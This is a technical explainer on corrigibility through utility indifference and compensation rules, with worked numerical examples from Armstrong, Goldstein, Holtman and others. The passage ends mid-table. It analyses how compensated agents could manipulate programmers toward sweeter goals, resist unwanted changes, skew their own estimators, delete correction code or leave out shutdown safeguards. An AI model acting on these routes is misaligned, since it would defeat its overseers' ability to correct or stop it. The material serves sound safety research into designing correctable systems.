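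The agent's search for a time machine is consistent with its original goal, because it already wanted its later self to search when people switched it on. A higher discount rate makes the problem arise sooner. Armstrong mentions designs that discount by 90% per second, in which the weight falls to 0.1% in three seconds. If the weights are also higher the further back you go before the first year, the agent has a reason to start looking immediately, since even a tiny chance of influencing the early universe would be enormously valuable to it.

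Armstrong's solution is to replace the goal as time passes and compensate the agent each time. The new goal gives full weight to the present and less to later times, as the old one did at the start. It gives past times a much smaller weight, which could be zero. Armstrong suggests making this correction regularly or perhaps continuously. If gₛ is the amount of good done in year s, and the past has zero weight, the agent in year t chooses the action with the highest expected value of

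gₜ + 0.9gₜ₊₁ + 0.81gₜ₊₂ + …

The agent therefore works for the present and the future, and its later selves have no reason to return to the year people switched it on.

Suppose an agent does 1 unit of good every year forever and discounts each year by a factor of 0.9 relative to the year before. At the start, it expects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A year later, under the old goal, the past year is worth 1 and the years ahead are worth 9, which again makes 10. Under the new goal, the past year is worth nothing, but discounting restarts from the present, so the years ahead are worth 10. The compensation is the difference between these two totals, which is zero. If the possibility of time travel added 0.5 to the total under the old goal, the compensation would be 0.5, so the agent would have no reason to keep that goal.

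A trader can't exploit this kind of continuous change the way it can exploit daily changes between paperclips and staples. Under both the old and new goals, a result is worth 0.9 times as much as the same result a year earlier, so the agent would make the same choices between future results under either goal. The goals differ only in how much past results are worth and in overall scale.

The agreement depends on discounting by the same percentage every year. Suppose instead that an agent gives full weight to results today and half weight to results on any later day, and that a compensated change makes each new day "today". On Monday it values 3 units on Wednesday at 1.5 and 2 units on Tuesday at 1, so it pays a trader a small fee to exchange the 2 for the 3. On Tuesday it values the 2 units at 2 and the 3 units at 1.5, so it pays another fee to reverse the exchange and ends up where it started,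 minus two fees. The compensation doesn't help, because on Monday the agent plans as if it will keep Monday's goal.

Armstrong notes that the correction doesn't fully remove the agent's desire to travel through time either. The agent could create subagents (other agents that work for it) to research time travel and bring extra resources back to the present. The corrections stop its later selves from caring about the present, but the current agent still gives the present full weight. He suggests capping the utility at any given time, so that a visit from the future could achieve little, and raising the cap as time passes.

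Readers questioned the example. One argued that time travel would be valuable even without discounting, because resources grow over time and an agent would want to invest them as early as possible. Another thought that 0.1% was too high a probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Someone replied that exponential discounting eventually makes up for almost any such difference. Another 100 orders of magnitude delays the problem by about 2,200 years at a discount rate of 10% a year, but by only 100 seconds at 90% per second. The same person also said that discounting shouldn't be used at all, except that certain agent designs might need it as a practical tool.

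### Weighing present and future goals together

An agent that gave some weight to its future goals would be harder to exploit. *Corrigibility thoughts I* argues that an agent must care at least a little about every goal it might receive if extra options are never to lower expected utility. For example, an agent that cared only about paperclips would agree to destroy every staple in return for a fraction of a paperclip, which would leave its programmers worse off if they later wanted staples. The post warns that the boundaries of its model are very unclear, even where the results are formal.

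In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed a general theory of this kind for people whose values change. An agent scores each outcome by a weighted average of the agent's present and future utilities, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. If the agent with 64 paperclips gives equal weight to its two goals, each paperclip and each staple is worth a half every day. Its 64 paperclips are worth 32, and the 32 staples the trader offers are worth 16, so it refuses the trade. As long as the weights stay the same, it never gives up two items for one.

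Goldstein's feedback draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies Pettigrew's theory to agents that let people change their goals. In one example, an agent has made 500 paperclips, worth 1 each under its present goal. If it keeps that goal, it will make another 500, and the result will be worth 1,000 under both its present and future goals. If it adopts a goal under which staples are worth 10 each, it will make 500 staples instead. The result will then be worth 500 under its present goal and 5,000 under its future goal, an average of 2,750. Since this is more than 1,000, the agent accepts the new goal.

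The drawback is that the agent now has a stake in which goal comes next. Because 2,750 is more than 1,000, it has a reason to install the staple goal itself or to manipulate people into installing it. Goldstein calls a goal that yields more utility for the same work "sweeter", and acknowledges that the agent has an incentive to seek sweeter goals.

The agent may also resist a goal that isn't sweet enough. If staples were worth 1 each, the change would be worth 500 under both goals, and the agent would refuse. To make the average at least 1,000, each staple would have to be worth at least 3. If the agent later faced the same choice about a third product, each item would have to be worth at least 9. After ten such changes, the minimum would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Goldstein suggests starting with a "dull" utility function to leave room for sweeter ones, but that room would soon run out if utility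 had any fixed limit.

One of Goldstein's proposed remedies adjusts the weights so that the agent is indifferent. If staples are worth 10 each, the weights must be 8/9 for the present goal and 1/9 for the future one, since 8/9 × 500 + 1/9 × 5,000 = 1,000. If staples are worth 100 each, the weights must be 98/99 and 1/99, so the future goal gets less weight as staples become more valuable.

The weights work only if they are updated as the agent's forecasts change. With weights of 8/9 and 1/9, if the agent discovers that it could make 600 staples instead of 500, the average rises to about 1,111 and the agent seeks the change. If it can make only 400, the average falls to about 889 and the agent resists. If staples are worth 1 each, no weights can work, because the change is worth 500 under both goals and so any average is also 500. Armstrong's rule avoids this problem because a constant can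 make up any finite difference.

Goldstein's other remedy penalises effort. The agent uses the weighted average only for actions that take little effort, and judges all others by its present goal alone. It would accept a new goal that people offer it, but wouldn't use a lot of computing power to manipulate them into offering one. Goldstein admits that it might still use many small, easy manipulations. Frequent changes would give it more opportunities to do so, and a series of easy actions can together take great effort. Goldstein suggests limiting the effort for each period and adding up the limits when judging a longer plan. In reply to a comment from Holtman, Goldstein acknowledged that the ideas for measuring effort, such as counting the computations or basic actions involved, are still sketchy.

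Goldstein prefers aggregation to indifference partly because aggregation can apply to any goal, while the indifference design of Soares and colleagues deals only with shutdown. In the same comment, Holtman objected that his own design already allows repeated changes of reward function. Aggregation also becomes less general if the agent keeps giving weight to past goals. Goldstein assumes that the agent gives them none, since otherwise there would always be a limit to how far people could change it. For example, if every goal so far had equal weight, the tenth goal would have only a tenth of the total.

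An agent can care about its future goals without trying to influence them if it has no way of doing so. In Armstrong's example with u + Xv, X could be written on the underside of a rock, where the agent can read it but can't change it. If the agent could change X, it would have a reason to do so in the version with an expected value of 9.75, where it gets 10 if X is +1 and 9.5 if X is −1. It would give up as much as 0.5 to turn a −1 into a +1.

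*Learning values versus indifference* explores a compromise in which compensation removes the agent's preference for one answer over another but preserves its desire to learn the answer. The post proposes raising or lowering the values of the two certain outcomes to the same level, but it reports many problems with this approach and doesn't give a working version.

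## What if the changes or the payments depend on what the agent does?

An agent can often influence which goal it receives next without touching the button or the wire. Suppose its programmers choose the goal by answering its questions. Armstrong notes that the agent could get the answer it prefers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, asking leading questions, or bribing or threatening them. *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that the agent could change the order in which it processes evidence, which its programmers would find hard to detect. Compensation removes the motive for all of these, but only if the agent's forecasts are honest, and the agent may be able to change its forecasts too.

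### The robot that hands out wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot can earn more at the bar by giving out extra wristbands at the door, and their model shows exactly how much more. For each guest, events happen in this order:

1. The guest arrives. Half the guests are adults, and the robot judges a guest's age correctly by appearance two times in three.
2. The robot gives the guest a wristband, refuses one, or asks for identification, which settles the matter but costs the robot 1.
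3. If the robot didn't ask, a human checks the guest with a probability of one in a hundred. If the robot made a mistake, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1.
4. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

If the robot goes by appearance, it is wrong about one guest in three, and the human catches one mistake in a hundred, so it loses an average of 1/300 per guest in penalties. Half the guests reach the bar with a wristband, so the robot expects 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300 per guest. If it gives everybody a wristband, it is wrong about half the guests and loses 1/200 in penalties. But 199 guests in 200 keep their wristbands and get a drink, so it expects 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100. Giving everybody a wristband adds 1/600 to the robot's penalties and 99/200 to what it gets at the bar, which is 297 times as much.

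With the corrective reward, the debit cancels the earnings at the bar, leaving only the robot's score at the door.

| Policy at the door | Score at the door | Earnings at the bar | Total without correction | Total with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for guests who look adult | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 | −1/300 |
| Wristbands for everybody | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 | −1/200 |
| Identification from everybody | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

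Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a version without a correction, which they call a causal counterfactual. The robot earns 1 for serving an adult whom the human has checked, loses 1 for serving a teenager whom the human has checked, and earns nothing for serving anyone else. The human has already corrected the checked guests' wristbands, so the robot gains nothing from false ones. At the bar, the robot usually doesn't know whom the human checked, but a guest who still has a wristband can't be a teenager who failed a check, so the robot serves them. People can therefore still use wristbands to control who gets a drink, which the policy counterfactual doesn't allow. The method depends on finding events, like the random check, that the agent can't influence.

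### Steering towards one goal or another

Armstrong's Lemma 4.2 is the corresponding result for utility functions, and concerns an agent that now pursues u and can arrange, without affecting u, whether it will receive v or w next. If it receives v, the value it expects from v cancels against the debit E(v|u→v), leaving E(u|u→u) + C. The terms for w cancel in the same way if it receives w, leaving the same expression. The constant C is already fixed, and by assumption this choice doesn't affect u, so the agent expects the same overall utility either way. Armstrong notes that w could be u itself, so the lemma also covers the choice between changing and not changing.

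A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* asked what would stop an agent from manipulating its programmers into replacing a hard goal with an easy one that gives it a very high score. The agent would gain nothing by doing this, because the debit rises with the score.

In Lemma 4.3, the agent knows that v comes next, and it can take an action a that changes the prospects for v but not for u. It calculates the debit at the moment of the change, after it has taken the action, so the two terms for v still cancel:

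E(v|a, u→v) − E(v|a, u→v) = 0

If v is worth 8 and the agent raises this to 20 by stockpiling steel, the debit also rises to 20. If the agent makes v worthless by selling all the steel, the debit falls to zero. The agent therefore has no reason to prepare for v or to sabotage it. The timing of the calculation matters, because if designers fixed the debit at 8 in advance, the agent could stockpile steel and keep the extra 12.

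An uncompensated agent that is uncertain about its values lacks this protection, even if it can't change how likely each value is to be right. In another of Armstrong's cake-or-death examples, the agent thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what matters. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy item, which it half values, so it expects 1.5. Suppose its programmers would tell it, if asked, that the hard item is the valuable one. Cakes and deaths would remain equally probable, but the agent would make only one of the hard item and expect 1, so it avoids asking. A compensated agent that switched from the mixed goal to valuing only the hard item would receive a credit of 1.5 and a debit of 1. It would expect 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5, so it would have no reason to avoid the answer.

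### Choosing when the change happens

Both lemmas cover a single change. In a chain of changes, an agent with influence over its programmers might choose when each change happens. It could wait for good news about its current goal, then provoke a change to lock in the credit. The following argument, which is not in Armstrong's paper, shows that the agent gains nothing on average from this timing if the chain has a last step, the utilities are bounded and the forecasts are correct.

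Write Kₜ(g) for the kept value of goal g at time t, and Cₜ for the running balance. While the agent pursues g, its expected overall utility is

Mₜ = Kₜ(g) + Cₜ

A change of goal leaves M as it was, whatever the agent knew when it provoked the change. Between changes, the average of Kₜ₊₁(g) is at most Kₜ(g), and it is lower if the agent doesn't do what is best for g. So no plan can make M rise on average at any step. At the last step nothing is left to forecast, so M is the overall utility the agent actually achieves. At the start, the agent can therefore expect at most M₀, the kept value of its first goal, and it can reach this average by always doing what is best for its current goal.

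Suppose the forecast for u starts at 10, and on each of two days the news raises or lowers it by 2 with equal probability. The agent plans to provoke a change at the first good news, or at the end of the second day if there is none. Half the time, the forecast rises to 12 on the first day and the agent changes then. Otherwise the forecast falls to 8, and the agent changes on the second day, when the forecast is either 10 or 6. Its average credit is 12/2 + 10/4 + 6/4 = 10, the same as if it had changed at the start.

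The argument also assumes that the kept value doesn't depend on whether a change is under way. That assumption fails in Holtman's factory, where delaying an upload also delays the imagined attack.

A commenter on Armstrong's 2016 post *Double indifference is better indifference* thought that an agent could gain from having its goal changed only in some cases. An agent that wants paperclips builds a second agent, then goes to sleep. The second agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with each number equally likely, and can turn each unit into a paperclip. It can also press a button that gives the sleeping agent the goal of making staples, and then produce 42 staples. If it never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average.

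In the commenter's plan, the second agent presses the button only if it receives 5 units or fewer. When it doesn't press the button, it makes an average of 8 paperclips. If the sleeping agent also receives a credit of 8 when the second agent presses the button, the plan is worth 42 − 42 + 8 = 8 in those cases too. Armstrong replied that the credit comes from worlds where the second agent presses the button and the signal fails. In those worlds the second agent has 1 to 5 units, so the credit averages 3. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, the same as never pressing the button.

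### Indifference is not restraint

Lemma 4.2 assumes that steering doesn't affect u. If steering benefits u even slightly, the agent will steer. The corrected drinks robot gains only 1/600 per guest from giving out wristbands by appearance, and this gain comes entirely from the human's random checks. If judging each guest's appearance took effort worth more than 1/600, the robot would stop doing it. It might then give everybody a wristband or give nobody one. It would have no preference, since either policy incurs 1/200 in penalties, but the venue would serve alcohol to teenagers under the first and sell almost no drinks under the second.

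The harm to people can be far larger than the benefit to the agent. Suppose an agent's programmers will choose v as its next goal if they can read its records, but will otherwise choose w by mistake. If preparing the records takes time worth 0.001 under u, the agent won't prepare them, however bad w would be for the programmers. In a long chain of changes, small savings like this can repeatedly bias the programmers' choices in the same direction. For example, an agent that saves time by giving short answers will do so before every change, so its programmers will choose each goal with too little information.

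Armstrong accepts that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. *Proper value learning through indifference* suggests a separate, possibly adjustable, module to regulate any positive desire to improve the agent's values. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for complete records would outweigh the 0.001 that the agent loses by making them. But the agent would then give up as much as 0.01 for records that nobody needed. Armstrong concedes that adding a preference for learning destroys the balance, though he thinks designers could estimate its effect precisely.

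### Changing the forecasts

The agent itself makes both forecasts in the compensation term. *Double Corrigibility* (Armstrong 2016) points out that the agent therefore isn't indifferent to changes in its estimator, the part that calculates expected values. If it foresees a change from u to v, it has an incentive to replace its estimator E with an E′ that overvalues u and undervalues v.

Suppose E values u at 10 and v at 8. Under E, the compensation term is 10 − 8 = 2, so the agent expects 8 + 2 = 10 after the change. If it installs an estimator that values u at 12 and v at 5, the term will be 12 − 5 = 7. The agent still uses E when it makes this decision, so it expects 8 + 7 = 15. An unintended forecasting error can produce a similar gain, but here the agent creates the error deliberately.

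The agent will also have to make its later decisions with the new estimator, which limits how far it will distort its judgement. Armstrong still thinks the agent can "twist it a bit". He adds that the agent would probably be indifferent again afterwards. People who examined its motives after the replacement might therefore find nothing wrong.

In a chain of changes, a constant distortion doesn't benefit the agent every time. Armstrong observes that the expected total of all the compensation terms is the value of the first goal minus the value of the last, because the credit and debit for each goal in between cancel. If E′ undervalues v by 3 both when the agent adopts v and when it gives v up, the agent gains 3 and later loses 3. To gain from every change, the agent needs an estimator that is pessimistic about each new goal and becomes more optimistic while the agent pursues it.

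### Double indifference

*Double indifference is better indifference* proposes a second compensation, which the agent receives when its estimator changes. Designers could make the agent completely indifferent to such changes, but it would then have no reason to adopt a more accurate estimator. Armstrong therefore cancels only the effect on compensation for changes of goal. In simplified notation, the second compensation is

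D = E(S_E − S − D_later | E→E′)

S is the total later compensation for goal changes, as calculated by whichever estimators the agent has at the time. S_E is the same total as calculated by the present estimator, E. D_later is the total of any further compensation for estimator changes. Subtracting S and D_later removes all the compensation the agent expects to receive later, and adding S_E replaces it with the correct amount according to E.

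*Example of double indifference* (2017) applies this to a coin toss. Under u, heads is worth 1 and tails 0, and under v, the values are reversed. The agent will change from u to v before the toss. E gives heads a probability of 0.5, but before the change the agent can adopt E′, which gives heads a probability of 1. If it keeps E, the compensation is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and its expected total is 0.5. If it adopts E′, the compensation is 1 − 0 = 1, and its expected total, calculated with E, is 1.5.

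Armstrong adds a decision after the change of goal, because it might seem foolish for the agent to ruin its judgement in this way. The agent can bet on tails, and the result counts equally under u and v. Suppose the stake is 0.1 and the agent gets back 0.4 if the coin lands tails, so the bet is worth 0.1 on a fair coin. The agent accepts the bet if it has E but rejects it if it has E′. It now expects 0.6 with E and still expects 1.5 with E′, so without the second compensation it would still choose E′.

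Armstrong also considers an estimator that is more accurate than E but biased towards heads. Suppose it predicts the toss correctly nine times in ten, and its only mistake is to predict heads when the coin lands tails. It predicts tails four times in ten and is always right when it does, so the agent wins a net 0.3 from the bet each time. The bet is therefore worth 0.12 on average instead of 0.1. The table shows the results as estimated by E.

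| Estimator | Expected v, including the bet | Compensation for the change of goal | Total without D | D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, which treats the coin as fair | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E′, which is certain of heads | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| The more accurate estimator | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.82 | −0.2 | 0.62 |

With the second compensation, the agent rejects E′ and adopts the more accurate estimator because it would bet better with that one. Without the bet, all three totals would be 0.5, so the agent would have no reason to protect its estimator.

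In *Double Corrigibility*, the agent's compensation was whatever it would have received for changes of goal if it had kept E. This design, which Armstrong later replaced, can make the agent undervalue a better estimator. Suppose a new estimator would raise the kept value of u from 10 to 12, and the value of v from 8 to 8.5. Under the earlier design, the agent's total compensation would stay at 10 − 8 = 2, so it would expect 8.5 + 2 = 10.5 instead of 10. It would give up at most 0.5 for the new estimator, although a pure u-maximiser would give up as much as 2. Under the later design, the compensation is 12 − 8.5 = 3.5, so the agent expects 12 and values the estimator as a u-maximiser would.

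The formula subtracts D_later because the agent could otherwise profit by changing its estimator and then changing it back. Suppose it adopts E′ briefly, knowing that it will return to E before it makes any decisions. When it returns, its present estimator, E′, calculates the correct compensation for the change of goal as 1, while E will calculate 0, so the return brings a payment of 1. Subtracting this payment when the agent first adopts E′ removes the profit. Armstrong calls the definition recursive but not circular, because each payment depends only on later ones.

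These payments could become large if the estimator changes many times. If S_E and S never differ by more than B, the last payment is at most B, the one before it is at most 2B, and the bound keeps doubling for each earlier payment. *Double indifference is better indifference* leaves open when the sums converge.

### Estimators that agree on average

The second compensation is always zero if the agent's estimators are sequentially unbiased, which means that

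Eᵢ(Eⱼ(X)) = Eᵢ(X)

for every quantity X and every estimator Eⱼ that comes after Eᵢ. An agent with such estimators can't predict whether its later forecasts will be higher or lower than its present ones.

The proof in *Double indifference is better indifference* starts with the last change of estimator before a change of goal. At that point D_later is zero, so D is the expected difference between the compensation E would calculate and the compensation E′ will calculate. If the estimators are sequentially unbiased, this difference is zero. The same argument then applies to each earlier change of estimator, working backward. Ordinary compensation is therefore enough for an agent that changes its forecasts only by correctly updating on evidence.

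In the coin example, both alternatives to E violate the condition. E gives heads a probability of 0.5, but according to E, E′ is certain to give 1 and the more accurate estimator will give 0.6 on average. A more accurate estimator can therefore still distort the compensation.

Agents with limited computing power also revise their forecasts by thinking longer, so conservation of expected evidence doesn't guarantee that their estimators are sequentially unbiased. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied a related law for heuristic estimators, hypothetical algorithms that estimate the value of a mathematical expression from formal arguments about it.

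Double indifference removes only the advantages that the agent can foresee with its current estimator. That estimator must also make sensible forecasts about itself and any possible replacement, which is difficult because almost any action could indirectly affect the estimator. *Double Corrigibility* therefore adds an adjustment to each action's value for every estimator the action might lead to.

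In a comment on *Double Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this kind of surgery on utility functions "at best plan C". His first choice was an agent that accepts correction because it is uncertain about human values and its own reasoning. His second was an agent that satisfies people's short-term preferences, including their preference that it follow direct instructions. Armstrong replied that people will need such surgery less as their understanding improves.

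### An agent that predicts itself

Even an honest estimator has to predict the agent's own behavior. The debit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward is what the agent expects to earn under its own policy. To choose a policy, the agent therefore needs to know its reward, which it can't calculate without knowing its policy.

The drinks robot can resolve this circularity. Suppose a guest with a wristband reaches the bar. If the robot predicted that it would refuse the guest, the debit is 0. Serving the guest would earn it 1, so it serves them and the prediction is wrong. If it predicted that it would serve the guest, the debit is 1. Serving is still better than refusing by 1, so it serves them and the prediction is right.

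The robot can find the consistent prediction by working backwards. The correction is already fixed when the robot reaches the bar, so the best action there doesn't depend on the correction. Once the robot knows what it will do at the bar, it can calculate the debit and decide what to do at the door. This method works for any chain with a last step, and Holtman's proof shows how discounting can extend the method to an endless run.

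This solution works only if the robot can decide again at the bar. If it could bind itself to a policy for the whole evening, it would have no reason to prefer serving guests with wristbands to refusing everybody, because refusing everybody would lower its earnings and the debit by the same amount.

### Löbian limits

To work backwards, the agent must know what its later self will do. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent has the true model of the world, and their robot faces only a few possible situations. A more realistic agent may have to predict a later self that reasons at least as well as it does, without being able to do all of that reasoning in advance. If it uses proofs to make the prediction, it faces the "Löbian problems" that *Proper value learning through indifference* mentions.

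The name comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to any formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove everything, including contradictions, so a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

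Suppose an agent relies only on proofs, and its later self will follow a plan for v once it has proved that the plan brings at least 8. The agent doesn't yet know the plan or the proof. It could try to justify a debit of 8 now by proving that anything its later self proves is true, but Löb's theorem prevents this if both use the same formal system. It might be able to prove that a weaker system is reliable, but then its reasoning would become weaker at every change, which would be a serious problem in a long chain.

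If the agent debited less than 8 because it couldn't justify more, it would profit when its later self found the plan, as it would from any other undervalued goal.

Löb's theorem concerns proofs, so it doesn't directly limit an agent that uses probabilities. But a probabilistic estimator still has to make forecasts about statements that refer to its own forecasts. Armstrong's coin model in *Example of double indifference* ignores self-referential sentences, a simplification he calls "illegitimate in general".

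A consistent solution must satisfy two conditions. First, the agent must follow the policy it predicted once the compensation based on that prediction is fixed. Second, its forecast for each new goal must equal, on average, the forecast its later estimator will make when the agent gives that goal up. If the forecasts differ, double indifference can correct for the difference, but only as far as the agent can predict its later estimator's errors.

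## What if an update alters the compensation rule itself?

A compensated agent maximises an overall utility U, which contains its current goal, the running balance and the compensation rule. The agent lets people replace the current goal only because of the compensation rule, and it has no comparable reason to let them replace the rule itself.

A reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* who worried about saboteurs and memory faults distinguished an "outer" function U, which the agent would defend, from an "inner" function v, which it wouldn't. Armstrong replied that the agent accepts a new v only through the designated channel. This depends on writing the permitted changes into U, for example certain types of conversation with certain people. The agent then defends that list as part of U.

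The same reader imagined an agent that wants more memory and swaps its utility function for one that takes up less space. Armstrong's answer covers this case too. Suppose the agent would achieve 10 of u if it kept u as its goal, but only 2 if it switched to the compressed goal. It gets no credit for the swap, so it switches only if the extra memory is worth more than 8. The agent has no similar reason to keep the record of its running balance, because the balance is a constant and deleting it wouldn't change any later decision.

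Another commenter worried about who would be in charge of the update routine, and what would happen if they were corrupt or made a mistake. An agent that defends U doesn't help much here, because it will also defend any mistake the programmers made in the rule or in the list of people who may change the goal.

### A message that ends compensation

Suppose the programmers foresee this and write U so that each change follows whatever compensation rule is in force at the time. They also reserve a message that ends compensation. The agent's current goal, u, is worth 10 if kept, and the agent knows that a change to v is coming. Armstrong doesn't discuss such a message, but we can work out the agent's incentives from his formula.

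If v is worth 30 and the rule is still in force, the overall utility after the change is v − 30 + 10, so the agent expects 10. If the message repealing the rule arrives first, the change adds no compensation terms and the agent expects 30. The agent therefore wants the programmers to send the message, and would even sacrifice all of u to get it sent, because u no longer counts after an uncompensated change.

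If v is worth only 3, the agent expects 10 with the rule and 3 without it. It would give up to 7 units of u to stop the message. If the message gets through, the agent has a reason to block the change to v, since keeping u would still give it 10.

The programmers could compensate the agent for the message as well. When the message arrives, a second rule would add a constant equal to what the agent expects with the first rule minus what it expects without that rule.

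| Value of v | Expected U if the rule stays | Expected U after a repeal | Constant that balances the repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | +7 |

The last row assumes that the agent can't block the change to v. If it could block the change at a loss of 1, it would expect 9 after the repeal, and the constant would be 1 instead of 7. To apply the second rule, the agent therefore has to predict how well it will resist later changes once the first rule is gone.

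The programmers may have made a mistake in the second rule too. If another message can end the second rule, an agent that expects 30 from v will want both messages, because together they are worth 20 to it. A third rule could balance the loss of the second, but then somebody has to decide whether people may change the third.

### Where the rules can stop

A rule could cover its own repeal by compensating the agent one last time as it ended, so that the agent would again expect 10 either way. This doesn't by itself end the regress, because the programmers must still decide whether a message can cancel the last compensation. If one can, the agent has a reason to seek or prevent that message. Otherwise, the last compensation is a permanent part of U.

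The regress can end in a top rule that nobody can change. Such a rule is safe from manipulation, but any errors in it are permanent. Suppose the rule should debit the 8 units of v that the agent would achieve if it kept v, but the programmers wrote it to debit only the 3 units the agent will achieve before w replaces v. The agent then gains 5 units from each such change. With twenty such changes ahead, it would lose 100 units under a corrected rule, so it will protect the faulty rule as firmly as it would protect a good one. Holtman's 2020 design has a top rule of this kind, because people can replace the payload reward function but not the container.

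The alternative is a top rule that people can correct without compensating the agent. The agent then has a stake in every correction, and its size depends on how the values of the two goals compare. The programmers could remove the stake by rescaling the next goal. Dividing every value under v by 3 doesn't change what a v-maximiser does, but it reduces the worth of v from 30 to 10, the same as u, so the agent no longer minds whether the message arrives. This works only while the forecasts hold. If the prospects for u then fall to 6, the agent wants the message to arrive, and if they rise to 15, it wants to stop the message. A shutdown value set in advance has the same weakness, and Armstrong introduced compensation to fix it.

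### Deleting the correction

Even if nobody else can change the rule, an agent that can modify itself might let it decay. In the example with the message, the agent counts whatever it will collect under the rule in force at the time. If it instead scores the future by its current rule, it has a reason to protect that rule until the next change. Without the rule, it would start preparing for v and neglect u, which would lower its credit for u under the current rule.

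The agent has no reason to protect the compensation rule for changes after the one from u to v. Whether it receives compensation when w replaces v affects only how well it achieves v and w, and both cancel out of its present calculation if the debits are honest forecasts. It would delete the code that handles later changes to gain even a thousandth of a unit of u.

Armstrong and O'Rourke had a similar problem in mind when they proposed leaving the agent a small share, ε, of the new goal's value. The share makes most sense as protection against the agent dropping the whole transition. Suppose u is worth 10 and v is worth 100. With the full debit, the agent expects 10 whether it changes to v or stays with u. With ε = 0.01, the debit is 99 and the agent expects 10 + 100 − 99 = 11 from the change, so it would give up as much as 1 to keep the mechanism working.

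The share is much too small to deter an agent that can delete the correction but keep the change. If the agent counts what it will collect after the deletion, it expects 100 without the correction and 11 with it.

Because the agent collects the share at every change, a chain of changes gives it more reason to maintain the mechanism. If it expects fifty changes, each to a goal worth 100 and each paying 1, it has 50 to lose if the mechanism breaks. But it would also give up as much as 1 unit of its current goal to bring about one extra change. A smaller ε would reduce the agent's interest in extra changes and in maintaining the mechanism by the same proportion. A flat payment of 1 per change would stop the agent from preferring goals with larger numbers, but it would still want more changes.

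### Neglected machinery

An agent may also neglect the physical equipment and software that a later goal requires. Soares and colleagues studied this in the case of a shutdown button. They set five requirements for the agent's utility function:

1. It makes the agent shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to cause a press.
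4. It makes the agent build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal goal.

Their version of compensation fails the fourth requirement. In their example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. The agent could make the machinery halt safely when somebody presses the button, but their Theorem 6 implies that it won't if doing so would set back its normal goal even slightly.

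Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 if the agent includes the stopping code and 10.01 if it doesn't. A safe halt is worth 0 under the shutdown goal, and runaway machinery is worth −1,000. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives a credit for the normal goal and a debit for the shutdown goal. With the stopping code, its total is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10. Without the code, its total is −1,000 + 10.01 − (−1,000) = 10.01. The debit exactly cancels the damage, so the agent leaves the code out, and would do so even if the damage were a million times greater.

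Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but they don't explain how. His lemmas suggest that it doesn't, because under them the agent is indifferent to anything that affects only its next goal.

The Arbital article on Armstrong's 2010 proposal describes a dilemma. If the agent calculates the compensation once and keeps it fixed, it will disapprove of future versions of itself that calculate a different figure. If it expects future versions to recalculate, any damage to the second goal raises the compensation, as in the construction project. The agent then behaves as if it didn't care about the second goal, and if it can modify itself, it won't keep its shutdown function. The article calls an agent's code reflectively consistent if the agent wouldn't want to modify it. A shutdown routine that programmers simply add to a paperclip maximiser isn't reflectively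 consistent, because the agent can see that removing the routine would lead to more paperclips.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related fault in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model where an AI system learns what a human wants. In one version of indifference, the reward for shutting down equals the reward the system would expect from the moment it reaches the button. The system may still prefer a route that avoids the button, or turn itself into an agent that has no button, because the compensation doesn't cover anything it loses on the way there. Carey suggests basing the shutdown reward on what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

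It isn't obvious how many resources an agent should devote to keeping itself correctable. Soares and colleagues see a tension between their fourth and fifth requirements, since an agent that maximises its normal goal exactly will devote none to preserving its shutdown behavior. But an agent told to preserve that behavior above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

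### A reward function inside the world

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that the negative result comes partly from how Soares and colleagues model the agent. They place its utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman calls such a function Platonic, and in his own model he places the utility function inside the world.

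A state of the world in his model has two parts: r, the reward function stored in the agent's computer, and x, everything else. After an action, these become s and y. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

r(rx, sy) + γV(r, sy)

The first term is the immediate reward according to r. V(r, sy) is the value, also according to r, of what an agent with reward function s would go on to do in world y. The agent therefore foresees that a future self with a different reward function will act on that function, and judges the results by its current one.

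Holtman tested the design on an earlier version of his car factory, in which people press a button once to stop petrol car production. As in the later version, a petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. At the press, the agent receives a correction equal to the value of the petrol-car function to an agent that has it, minus the value of the electric-car function to an agent that has that one.

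In one set of simulations, the agent could rewrite part of its reward function at the third step without losing any production. It was indifferent to raising the reward for electric cars before the press from 1 to 1.5, because it would still have built petrol cars. It refused to raise the reward to 2 or more, which could have led it to build electric cars. It also protected its instructions for after the press, refusing to raise the reward for a petrol car from −2 to 1 or more, though it was indifferent to raising it to 0.5.

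The agent protects these instructions because the debit refers to an imaginary agent whose electric-car function is intact. Suppose two steps remain after the press, the factory makes ten cars per step, and there is no discounting. The petrol-car function is worth 40 and the electric-car function 20.

| What happened before the press | Actual result by the electric-car function | Credit | Debit | Total |
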